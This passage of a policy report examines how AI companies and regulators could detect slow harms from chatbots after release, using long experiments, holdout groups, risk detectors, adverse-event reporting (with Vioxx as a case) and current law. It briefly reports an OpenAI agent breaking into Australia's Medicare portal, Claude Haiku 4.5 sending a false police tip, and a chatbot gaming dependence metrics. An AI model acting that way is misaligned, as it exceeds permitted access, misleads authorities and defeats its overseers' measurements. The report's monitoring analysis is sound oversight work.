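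This is reassuring about streaming films but much less so about cumulative harm. Two months is short, and the outcomes mostly measured how much people used a service, which can rise while they become worse off. A 5% error rate may also be too high for a change that affects teenagers' mental health, even if it is acceptable for choosing a page layout.

The exceptions also closely resemble sycophancy, because many involve content that people enjoy at first and later tire of. Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and other low-quality posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, viewing fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's.

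Sigerson and colleagues warn that companies end experiments early when the results look terrible, so they have little long-term evidence about the changes most likely to do harm. They also warn that an indicator can stop working once people try to improve it. For example, if users who return after seven days tend to stay for months, a team can send everyone a notification on the seventh day. More people will return, but they won't necessarily stay. Similarly, a developer could train a chatbot to keep telling users to call a friend, and its scores for encouraging dependence might improve whether or not anyone made the call.

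The experts concluded that there is no substitute for a well-run long experiment. A company needs at least a few of them even to find out whether its early indicators predict long-term outcomes.

### How Google measured what users learn to ignore

Google ran long experiments on the advertisements in its search results. Showing more advertisements increases clicks immediately, so it looks beneficial in a short test. But people who keep seeing poor advertisements learn to ignore them, which Google calls ads blindness. Suppose extra advertisements raise clicks by 5% immediately, but users gradually become 8% less willing to click. A two-week test would mostly show the gain, although clicks would eventually fall to about 3% below their original level.

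*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why running the test for longer did not work well. The immediate effect of extra advertisements varied with the season and with other changes to Google, and this variation could hide the slow change in users. So the team used two designs that cancel out the immediate effect.

In the first design, one group saw extra advertisements for several months while another saw the usual number. Both groups then saw the same number, so any remaining difference between them had to come from what the first group had learned. Testing doctors with the AI switched off works on the same principle. The drawback is that researchers can't measure the effect until the end.

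The second design gave results while the experiment was still running. Each day Google picked a new random group of people who had been seeing the usual number of advertisements and showed them the extra ones for that day only. That day, the new group and the long-exposed group saw the same thing, so any difference between them came from the long-exposed group's history.

Users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off. Sigerson and colleagues say that some changes to social media feeds take about a month to reach half their final effect. If such an effect follows the same kind of curve, a two-week test would capture 28% of it and a three-month test would capture 88%.

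Google used the results to cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say that this was good for both users and the business. That is the company's own account, but Google presumably believed the results, since it gave up immediate income because of them. Each study took about three months, so the team had very few data points for predicting the effect of other changes. The full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), reports that the quality of the advertisements people had already seen drove the learning.

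The second design could solve the problem, raised earlier, that a new model can change its users as well as the measurements. A company could compare people who have had the new model for six months with people who normally use the old one and get the new one for a day. Both groups would be using the same model that day, so if the first group questioned its answers less often, the likely reason would be their six months of use. The company would have to switch off the model's memory for the day so that the model didn't treat the two groups differently. This would work for behaviour that shows up in a single day's conversations, but not for loneliness.

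### Keeping people on an old model

A holdout group is a set of people whom a company keeps on an old version of a product, or without the product, for a long time so that it can compare them with everyone else. Facebook has kept one since 2013, a random 0.5% of users who are chosen when they sign up and see almost no advertisements. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) surveyed 53,166 users with and without advertisements in 2022. They offered each person money to give up Facebook for a month, with a small chance that the offer was real. The typical person wanted $31.95 in the group without advertisements and $31.04 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance.

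The study could reliably have detected a difference of about $3, so advertisements probably don't make Facebook much less valuable to the people who use it. But it surveyed only people who were still active, so it would have missed anyone the advertisements had driven away. Several authors worked for Meta, which owns Facebook. People without advertisements also spent more time on Facebook but did not value it significantly more, which is another reason not to treat time spent as a measure of wellbeing.

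An AI company that wanted to know what a year of updates does to people could copy this approach:

1. Choose a random sample of users before an update, and survey them.
2. Keep half of them on the old model for a year, and move the other half to the new one.
3. Survey everyone every few months, including people who have stopped using the product.
4. Compare the groups as originally assigned, even if some people have switched, because those who switch probably differ from those who don't.

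By the formula given earlier, detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people in each group. If 30% of the holdout group get the new model some other way, the difference between the groups shrinks by 30% and the number of people needed roughly doubles. A large company could easily find that many people, but keeping them on the old model would be harder because they could open an account with a rival in minutes.

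By the end of the year, the other half might have used four different models. The comparison would then show the updates' combined effect, which is what matters for a cumulative harm, but not which update was responsible. The company could find out by starting another holdout group at each update, though it would have to keep several old models running. A holdout group also can't reveal harm that the old and new models both cause. To detect that, some people have to go without AI, as in the deactivation trial, or get a new product later than others. Delaying a new product for a random half of its first users is probably the easiest option, because people don't have to give up anything they already have.

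The old model may also be worse. If the new one gives better medical advice, people in the holdout group could suffer from not having it, and if someone finds a security flaw in the old one, the company has to fix it. Medical researchers usually justify giving patients different treatments by saying that nobody knows which is better. That could apply to an update that makes a companion chatbot more affectionate, but hardly to one that stops it from encouraging self-harm. The company should therefore give everyone safety fixes and decide in advance what result would end the study.

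Facebook doesn't tell people which group they are in. Secrecy is much harder to defend in a study of mental health, but people who know they have the old model may feel cheated, and this may affect their survey answers. Researchers could ask people to consent to a randomly chosen version without telling them which one they got, though many would notice anyway.

### Detecting risky patterns in conversations

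A company can also look for warning signs in what its model writes. In the Microsoft paper *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm. In four of them, the model claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human past. In the other four, it says it needs the user, presents itself as a substitute for other people, promises to agree whatever happens, or helps someone invade another person's privacy.

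The best system uses a cheap statistical model to pick out suspicious replies, which a large language model then checks. On human-labelled replies, about 86% of the system's flags were correct and it found about 76% of the cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. In a sample of ordinary conversations, it flagged 1.5% of replies. The first stage cut the number of expensive checks by 97%, so a company could afford to run the system on a large service.

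The detectors are less reliable outside the conditions they were built for. On real conversations with the companion app Replika, only about three-quarters of the flags were correct, by a rough estimate. Role-play was particularly difficult to classify, because a companion that writes that it takes the user's hand could be claiming to have a body or telling a story. The training examples also came from only a few models. If a new model expresses affection in different words, the detectors may miss it, and the company would record a false improvement. To check the detectors, the company would need people to label a fresh sample of replies from each new model.

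Akpinar and colleagues also ran the detectors on 705 conversations from a study of people whose chats showed signs of delusion. After a reply that encouraged attachment, the next reply was about seven times as likely as an average one to do the same. This is a good reason to look at whole conversations, but it doesn't show that the behaviour builds up over time. Suppose one conversation in ten is a romantic role-play in which half of the replies are flagged, and no other conversation has any flags. The overall rate is 5%, but after one flag the chance of another is 50%, or ten times as high, even if the rate of flagged replies stays the same throughout each role-play.

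Akpinar and colleagues warn that a flag is not evidence of harm, and that nobody should use flags to judge individual users. Researchers still have to find out which patterns predict bad outcomes. In the UK trial, for instance, the warm models were more likely than the cold ones to produce text claiming to have feelings, but did no detectable harm to users' emotional health.

Researchers could validate the detectors by randomly varying how often a model behaves in one of these ways, following its users for a year or more, and measuring their health independently. If the groups with more flagged behavior ended up in worse health, the number of flags could serve as an early indicator, at least for similar models and users. Until then, a company whose flags double after an update has good reason to investigate, but it can't tell how many people it has harmed, if any.

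## Who has to look, report and act after release

Holdout groups and detectors only help if people run them and act on the results. Regulators have long experience of monitoring medicines and acting on the findings, and many proposals for AI borrow their main tool, the adverse-event report. It works well for harms people notice but has a poor record with slow, common ones.

### How a report becomes a warning

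An adverse-event report briefly describes something bad that happened to someone using a product. American drug companies have had to report suspected reactions since 1962, and doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, point out that such reporting lets a regulator learn about risks that nobody specified in advance.

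The regulator then looks for patterns. It can't calculate how often a drug causes an injury, because the database doesn't show how many people took the drug without trouble. So analysts compare proportions:

reporting ratio = share of this drug's reports that name the injury ÷ share of other drugs' reports that name it

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 reports about a new drug (3%) mention liver failure, compared with 0.5% of reports about other drugs, a ratio of 6. Analysts often treat a ratio as a signal if even a cautious estimate of it is above 2. Staff then read the reports, remove duplicates, look for other causes and check whether patients recovered when they stopped taking the drug. If staff still suspect the drug, the regulator can ask for a study, add a warning or take the drug off the market.

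Reporting by doctors works best for rare, distinctive injuries. Suppose a disease normally strikes one person in a million each year, and a drug causes it in one user in 10,000. A million users will have about 100 cases instead of one. Even if doctors report only a tenth of them, the regulator gets about ten reports of a disease that most doctors never see. Under-reporting on that scale is realistic. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported.

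### The painkiller Vioxx

Merck sold Vioxx (rofecoxib), mainly for arthritis, from May 1999 to September 2004. The drug raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common among people old enough to have arthritis. Suppose 10 in 1,000 such patients would have a heart attack each year without the drug, and 15 with it. A doctor with 40 patients on the drug would see a heart attack about every 20 months instead of every 30. No doctor could notice that difference, and each heart attack would have other possible explanations, such as the patient's age or smoking.

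When Merck withdrew Vioxx, its head of research said the worldwide reporting system "has not turned up anything that was of concern" (Pink Sheet, 2004). In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) searched the World Health Organization's database of reports and found that the signal for heart attacks appeared only in the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. The database eventually held 2,422 reports of heart attacks in Vioxx users, 93% of them about heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal. People reported them once the risk was in the news, and perhaps once lawyers were looking for clients. The search used three narrow diagnostic terms, so it may have missed some earlier reports, but the result is consistent with Merck's statement.

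Trials did detect the harm, but only after years. The table is based on Patadia and colleagues' account and the 2004 Senate testimony of Sandra Kweder, a senior official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Evidence | Available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 5,000 patients on Vioxx before approval | 1999 | No increase in heart attacks or strokes |
| VIGOR, a trial of 8,000 patients | 2000 | Heart attacks in 0.5% on Vioxx and 0.1% on naproxen, another painkiller |
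| Trial in Alzheimer's disease against a placebo (dummy pill), after 14 months | By April 2002 | No increase in risk |
| APPROVe, a trial against a placebo | September 2004 | More heart attacks and strokes, starting at 18 months |

VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was harming the heart or naproxen was protecting it. At first, many people believed naproxen was protective. The Alzheimer's trial then looked reassuring. Its patients differed from APPROVe's, so the two trials are not directly comparable, but a safety review that stopped at 14 months would have missed what APPROVe found at 18.

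Health records might have revealed the problem sooner. Patadia and colleagues analysed records covering 30 million people in four European countries and found that a signal appeared in the third quarter of 2000, with heart attacks 4.5 times as common during Vioxx use. Using British doctors' records, Moslemzadeh and colleagues found that the risk became detectable two years after launch when they compared each patient's Vioxx use just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier months. It took three years to become detectable when they compared patients with other Vioxx users.

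These dates are too optimistic because both teams knew what they were looking for. The European analysis did not correct for other causes, and its ratio of 4.5 in the first few months is hard to reconcile with a placebo trial in which no added risk appeared until month 18. The British method exaggerates a risk while prescriptions are rising, as they were just after launch. By about 2001, the records would probably have justified a placebo trial focused on the heart, but not a withdrawal.

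Counts of hospital admissions are even weaker evidence. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that stays for heart attacks at two Boston hospitals rose 18.5% while Vioxx was on sale, and that they closely tracked national prescriptions for Vioxx and a similar drug. But doctors adopted a more sensitive definition of a heart attack in 2000, which would have raised the count anyway.

The delay harmed many people. David Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated that Vioxx caused heart attacks or strokes in between 88,000 and 139,000 Americans, according to the Center for Progressive Reform (2005).

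Like heart attacks, loneliness, depression and loss of skill are common and have many causes. Voluntary reports would probably work better for something unusual that points to a possible cause, such as a delusion about a particular chatbot.

### Reporting systems for AI

The FDA already collects reports on medical devices that use AI. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports linked to 823 such devices between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. Their makers may have been more diligent about reporting, so this doesn't mean that those devices were the worst. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and about a third gave no date. Two were classified as deaths, but neither linked the death to the device.

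The reporting categories are a bigger problem for slow harms, because a report has to describe a death, an injury or a malfunction. If an AI tool gets gradually worse because the patient population has changed, or works less well for one ethnic group, it hasn't malfunctioned in the usual sense. Each wrong answer may also look like an ordinary mistake.

Gailmard and colleagues propose a broader reporting system for AI. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as security breaches and malicious behaviour by a model. The list would start narrow, because too many trivial reports can make serious ones easy to miss, and regulators would revise it as they learned more. Users and other companies could report lesser harms voluntarily. Companies that reported promptly and honestly would get some protection from penalties, much as American pilots do when they report near misses.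 Existing agencies would handle reports in their own fields, and researchers would have access to anonymised data.

This is a sensible design for sudden failures, but a slow harm would reach the regulator through the voluntary channel, if at all. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator can't tell from reports how common a harm is without also knowing how much people use the system, and that people can't report an event they haven't recognised. The second limit was the difficulty with the college student in the first section.

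Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, would extend reporting to subtle psychological harms. They compare the task to clinical supervision, in which a senior colleague regularly reviews a therapist's work with patients and looks for patterns, so that patients don't have to notice them themselves. They say that monitoring after release for psychological outcomes other than acute crises is still rare.

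### What the law requires

The table shows how the main rules stood in early December 2026, and whether each would register a harm that involves no incident.

| Rule | Status | What it requires | Would it register a harm with no incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Monitoring plan, reports of serious incidents | Possibly, for the uses it covers |
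| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | In force | Reports of serious incidents | Probably not |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Reports of critical safety incidents | No |
| California SB 243 (companion chatbots) | In force, with annual reports from July 2027 | Yearly count of referrals to crisis services | Partly |
| Three proposals in Congress | Not law | Mainly evaluation of frontier models | Probably not |

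The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring real monitoring. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days and sooner for a death. The EU postponed its high-risk rules in 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) to those built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

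According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The monitoring and reporting duties are in a later chapter, but they concern high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect until the rules defining those systems apply.

A monitoring plan could catch a slow harm, such as a hiring tool's bias growing each year. But the plan mainly has to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, and a tool can keep meeting them while the recruiters using it lose the ability to judge candidates themselves. Most companion chatbots are also not on the high-risk list, which covers areas such as hiring, credit and policing.

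The incident rules have a different weakness. A serious incident can include serious harm to someone's health, so a breakdown after months of using a chatbot might qualify. But the reporting deadline runs from when the provider finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and that is hard to establish when harm is slow. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office will be the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and will receive serious-incident reports. This 2026 change may help the office notice patterns too faint to see in any one country.

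California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, so a chatbot that made ten million people slightly more depressed would not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on incident reports, with a deadline of 72 hours. California's SB 243 is more promising because it requires an annual count of crisis referrals, whether or not there has been an incident. But without the number of users, a rising count might only mean that the product is growing.

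Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three congressional proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators would be well placed to notice slow changes in users, but only if someone told them to look.

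Developers may also have duties under medical law. Williams and colleagues report that Australia's medicines regulator has said general-purpose AI may count as a medical device when people use it for a medical purpose. Developers would then have to either stop people from using the product for health support or show that it is safe for that use.

Even in medicine, only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after release, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026). Williams and Scurrell credit the figure to "Dolin et al. (2026)", which is *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025). Dolin, Li and colleagues took it from an earlier review, and their own paper covers tools that make predictions, such as reading scans, but not chatbots.

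Hospitals can monitor a tool themselves even when it has no monitoring plan. But *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a survey in which only 58.1% of American hospitals monitored tools themselves in 2024, and most of those did not check continuously for drift.

### Agent incidents that came to light late

An incident in 2026 shows that even a single, clear event can take months to surface. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

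In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police criticised the two-month delay before Anthropic detected and reported it.

Both incidents were easier to detect than the harms in this report because each happened at a definite time, left a digital trace and affected an organisation that could complain. A company that takes two months to find a false police tip is unlikely to notice quickly that its users have become slightly lonelier over a year.

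Reporting deadlines would solve only part of the problem, because they usually start when the company becomes aware of an incident. A 15-day or 72-hour deadline shortens the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. To shorten the time before discovery, a law would have to require companies to search their own records regularly.

### Outside auditors and monitoring by age

Companies may also not look hard for evidence against their own products. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute draws on earlier research on regulation to argue that firms lack the independence that monitoring requires, and that corporate routines can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants. Other scholars reply that only the developers have the expertise and money to do the monitoring. Both can be right, in which case companies should collect the data and someone else should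 check it.

How much an outsider can check depends on access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that a company's own staff can examine everything, a trusted auditor or regulator usually sees part of it, and most outside researchers can only send prompts and read the replies. Sending prompts may show that a model has become more sycophantic, but it shows nothing about the users. An auditor of slow harms therefore needs usage data and the right to survey people.

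The auditor and the company also have to agree in advance on what counts as failure. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness, so more data would not have settled the argument.

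Williams and Scurrell want outside evaluators to organise their work by age, because developers mostly test for a typical adult. They divide life into six stages and suggest measures for each. The measures for teenagers include how long they take to stop a conversation and how much time they spend with AI compared with people. Those for adults under 26 include how well they work without AI as their careers progress. People over 65 score high on four of the scheme's five kinds of vulnerability, more than any other group, yet most existing protections are for children.

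The point about older people is a useful corrective, since they often still control large savings and their own medical decisions. But the scheme is a synthesis of other research, and nobody has tested whether it predicts who gets hurt. Monitoring by age also requires many more people. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 12,600 people split between two groups, so detecting it separately in six age groups takes about 76,000.

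### Cost, privacy and control of the data

Monitoring after release doesn't have to delay useful products, because they are already on sale, but some companies may be unable to afford it. Paying 12,600 people $10 for each of four surveys would cost about $500,000, which is trivial for a leading AI developer but could ruin a small one. Duties should therefore grow with the number of users. Regulators need money as well. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024.

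Privacy is a harder objection. The most informative study would link people's conversations with a chatbot to their medical records, and many people would hate that, with good reason. The Google-led *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, by Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), says complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own, but also warns that privacy problems and separate data systems hinder tracking of health outcomes.

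In the British study of Vioxx, researchers worked with anonymised records, and in the European project the owners of each database extracted the data themselves using shared definitions. An AI company could similarly run an auditor's analysis on its own servers and release only the totals. This would protect users' privacy from the auditor, but the company would still hold their conversations. Any analysis that links chats to users' health should be limited to volunteers, even though they may not be typical.

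That compromise leaves the data with the developer, so outsiders would need to know how the company had defined and selected the figures, as with Waymo's mileage data. Lin and colleagues also discuss California's reports on self-driving cars, in which companies stated for years how often test cars handed control back to a driver. The companies chose their own routes and conditions, so outsiders couldn't tell from the numbers whose cars were safer.

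A law could reduce this dependence at fairly low cost by requiring large developers to publish a few figures every month, such as the number of users by age group, hours of use and the dates of model changes. Those figures would supply the base rates that incident reports lack. An auditor could check them against the company's raw logs.

### How often alarms are false

More monitoring also means more false alarms. If an auditor tracks ten outcomes in six age groups and tests each at the usual 5% level, about three of the 60 comparisons will look significant by chance in each round of testing. Dolin and colleagues suggest using statistical tests that limit such errors. They also suggest testing whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed margin, instead of whether it has changed at all, because almost any trivial change is statistically significant in a large enough sample.

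Critics of precaution worry more about regulators acting on false alarms. For a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner searched the literature and found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. They then checked whether regulators had really acted as a precaution, and whether later evidence had shown the action to be unnecessary.

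Only four cases met both conditions: the 1976 US swine flu vaccinations, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and the response to southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In each of the other 84, the risk was real, the science was still unsettled, regulators had never acted, or the dispute was about trading one risk for another.

This is good evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable. It doesn't show that only 4 in 88 precautionary measures are mistaken, because the 88 were all cases that critics had called false alarms, and nobody counted all the measures that regulators have taken. Some of the unsettled cases may also turn out to be false alarms, and other reviewers might have sorted the cases differently. The false alarms did mostly economic damage, but the swine flu campaign also led to some deaths.

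### How much evidence should trigger action

It is better to ask for more evidence as the action becomes more burdensome than to require proof of either harm or safety in every case. Robert Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol was that nobody should act until someone had proved harm. The opposite rule, that a company must prove its product harmless, is just as unworkable, because no study can rule out every small or late effect.

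Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real, *H* the damage that an action would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the action. Acting is worthwhile when

p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

Suppose a new version of a companion chatbot may be making people lonelier. Pausing its release for three months would do 2 units of damage and prevent 40 if the suspicion is right, so the company should pause if it thinks the chance of real harm is above 5%. Banning the product would do 60 units of damage, because many users benefit from it, and prevent 100 if the suspicion is right, so a ban would require a probability above 60%. These numbers are invented and real ones would be very uncertain, but a pause will usually need far less evidence than a ban.

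A result can justify a pause even if it isn't statistically significant. Reversible steps also produce evidence, especially if a company first applies them to a randomly chosen half of its users. After the VIGOR trial of Vioxx produced its results in 2000, the FDA and Merck could have quickly warned doctors and started a placebo trial designed to measure heart risk, without first proving that the drug was dangerous. The FDA did not approve a label describing the risk until April 2002, nearly two years after it received the VIGOR results.

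For a ban, it seems reasonable to expect either a randomised trial or several independent studies that agree, along with a plausible mechanism and some reason to think that warnings or design changes would not be enough. Two cases call for exceptions. The threshold should be lower if the damage can't be undone, because waiting is then an irreversible choice. And if Cohen and colleagues are right that no safe test can expose a capable agent with a long-term plan, requiring evidence of harm before banning such agents would mean never banning them.

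Withdrawing or changing a product may harm its users even if the company can easily reverse the step. Someone who depends on an AI companion could be badly hurt if it disappeared or changed character overnight. For such products, it would often be better to stop new sign-ups first and change the model gradually for existing users.

Companies and regulators should also set the thresholds before release, when nobody knows whom the results will embarrass. For example, they might agree that the rollout stops if, after three months, people on the new model are lonelier than the holdout group by 0.05 standard deviations, and that an outside auditor makes the comparison. To continue anyway, the company would have to explain publicly why it had changed its mind.
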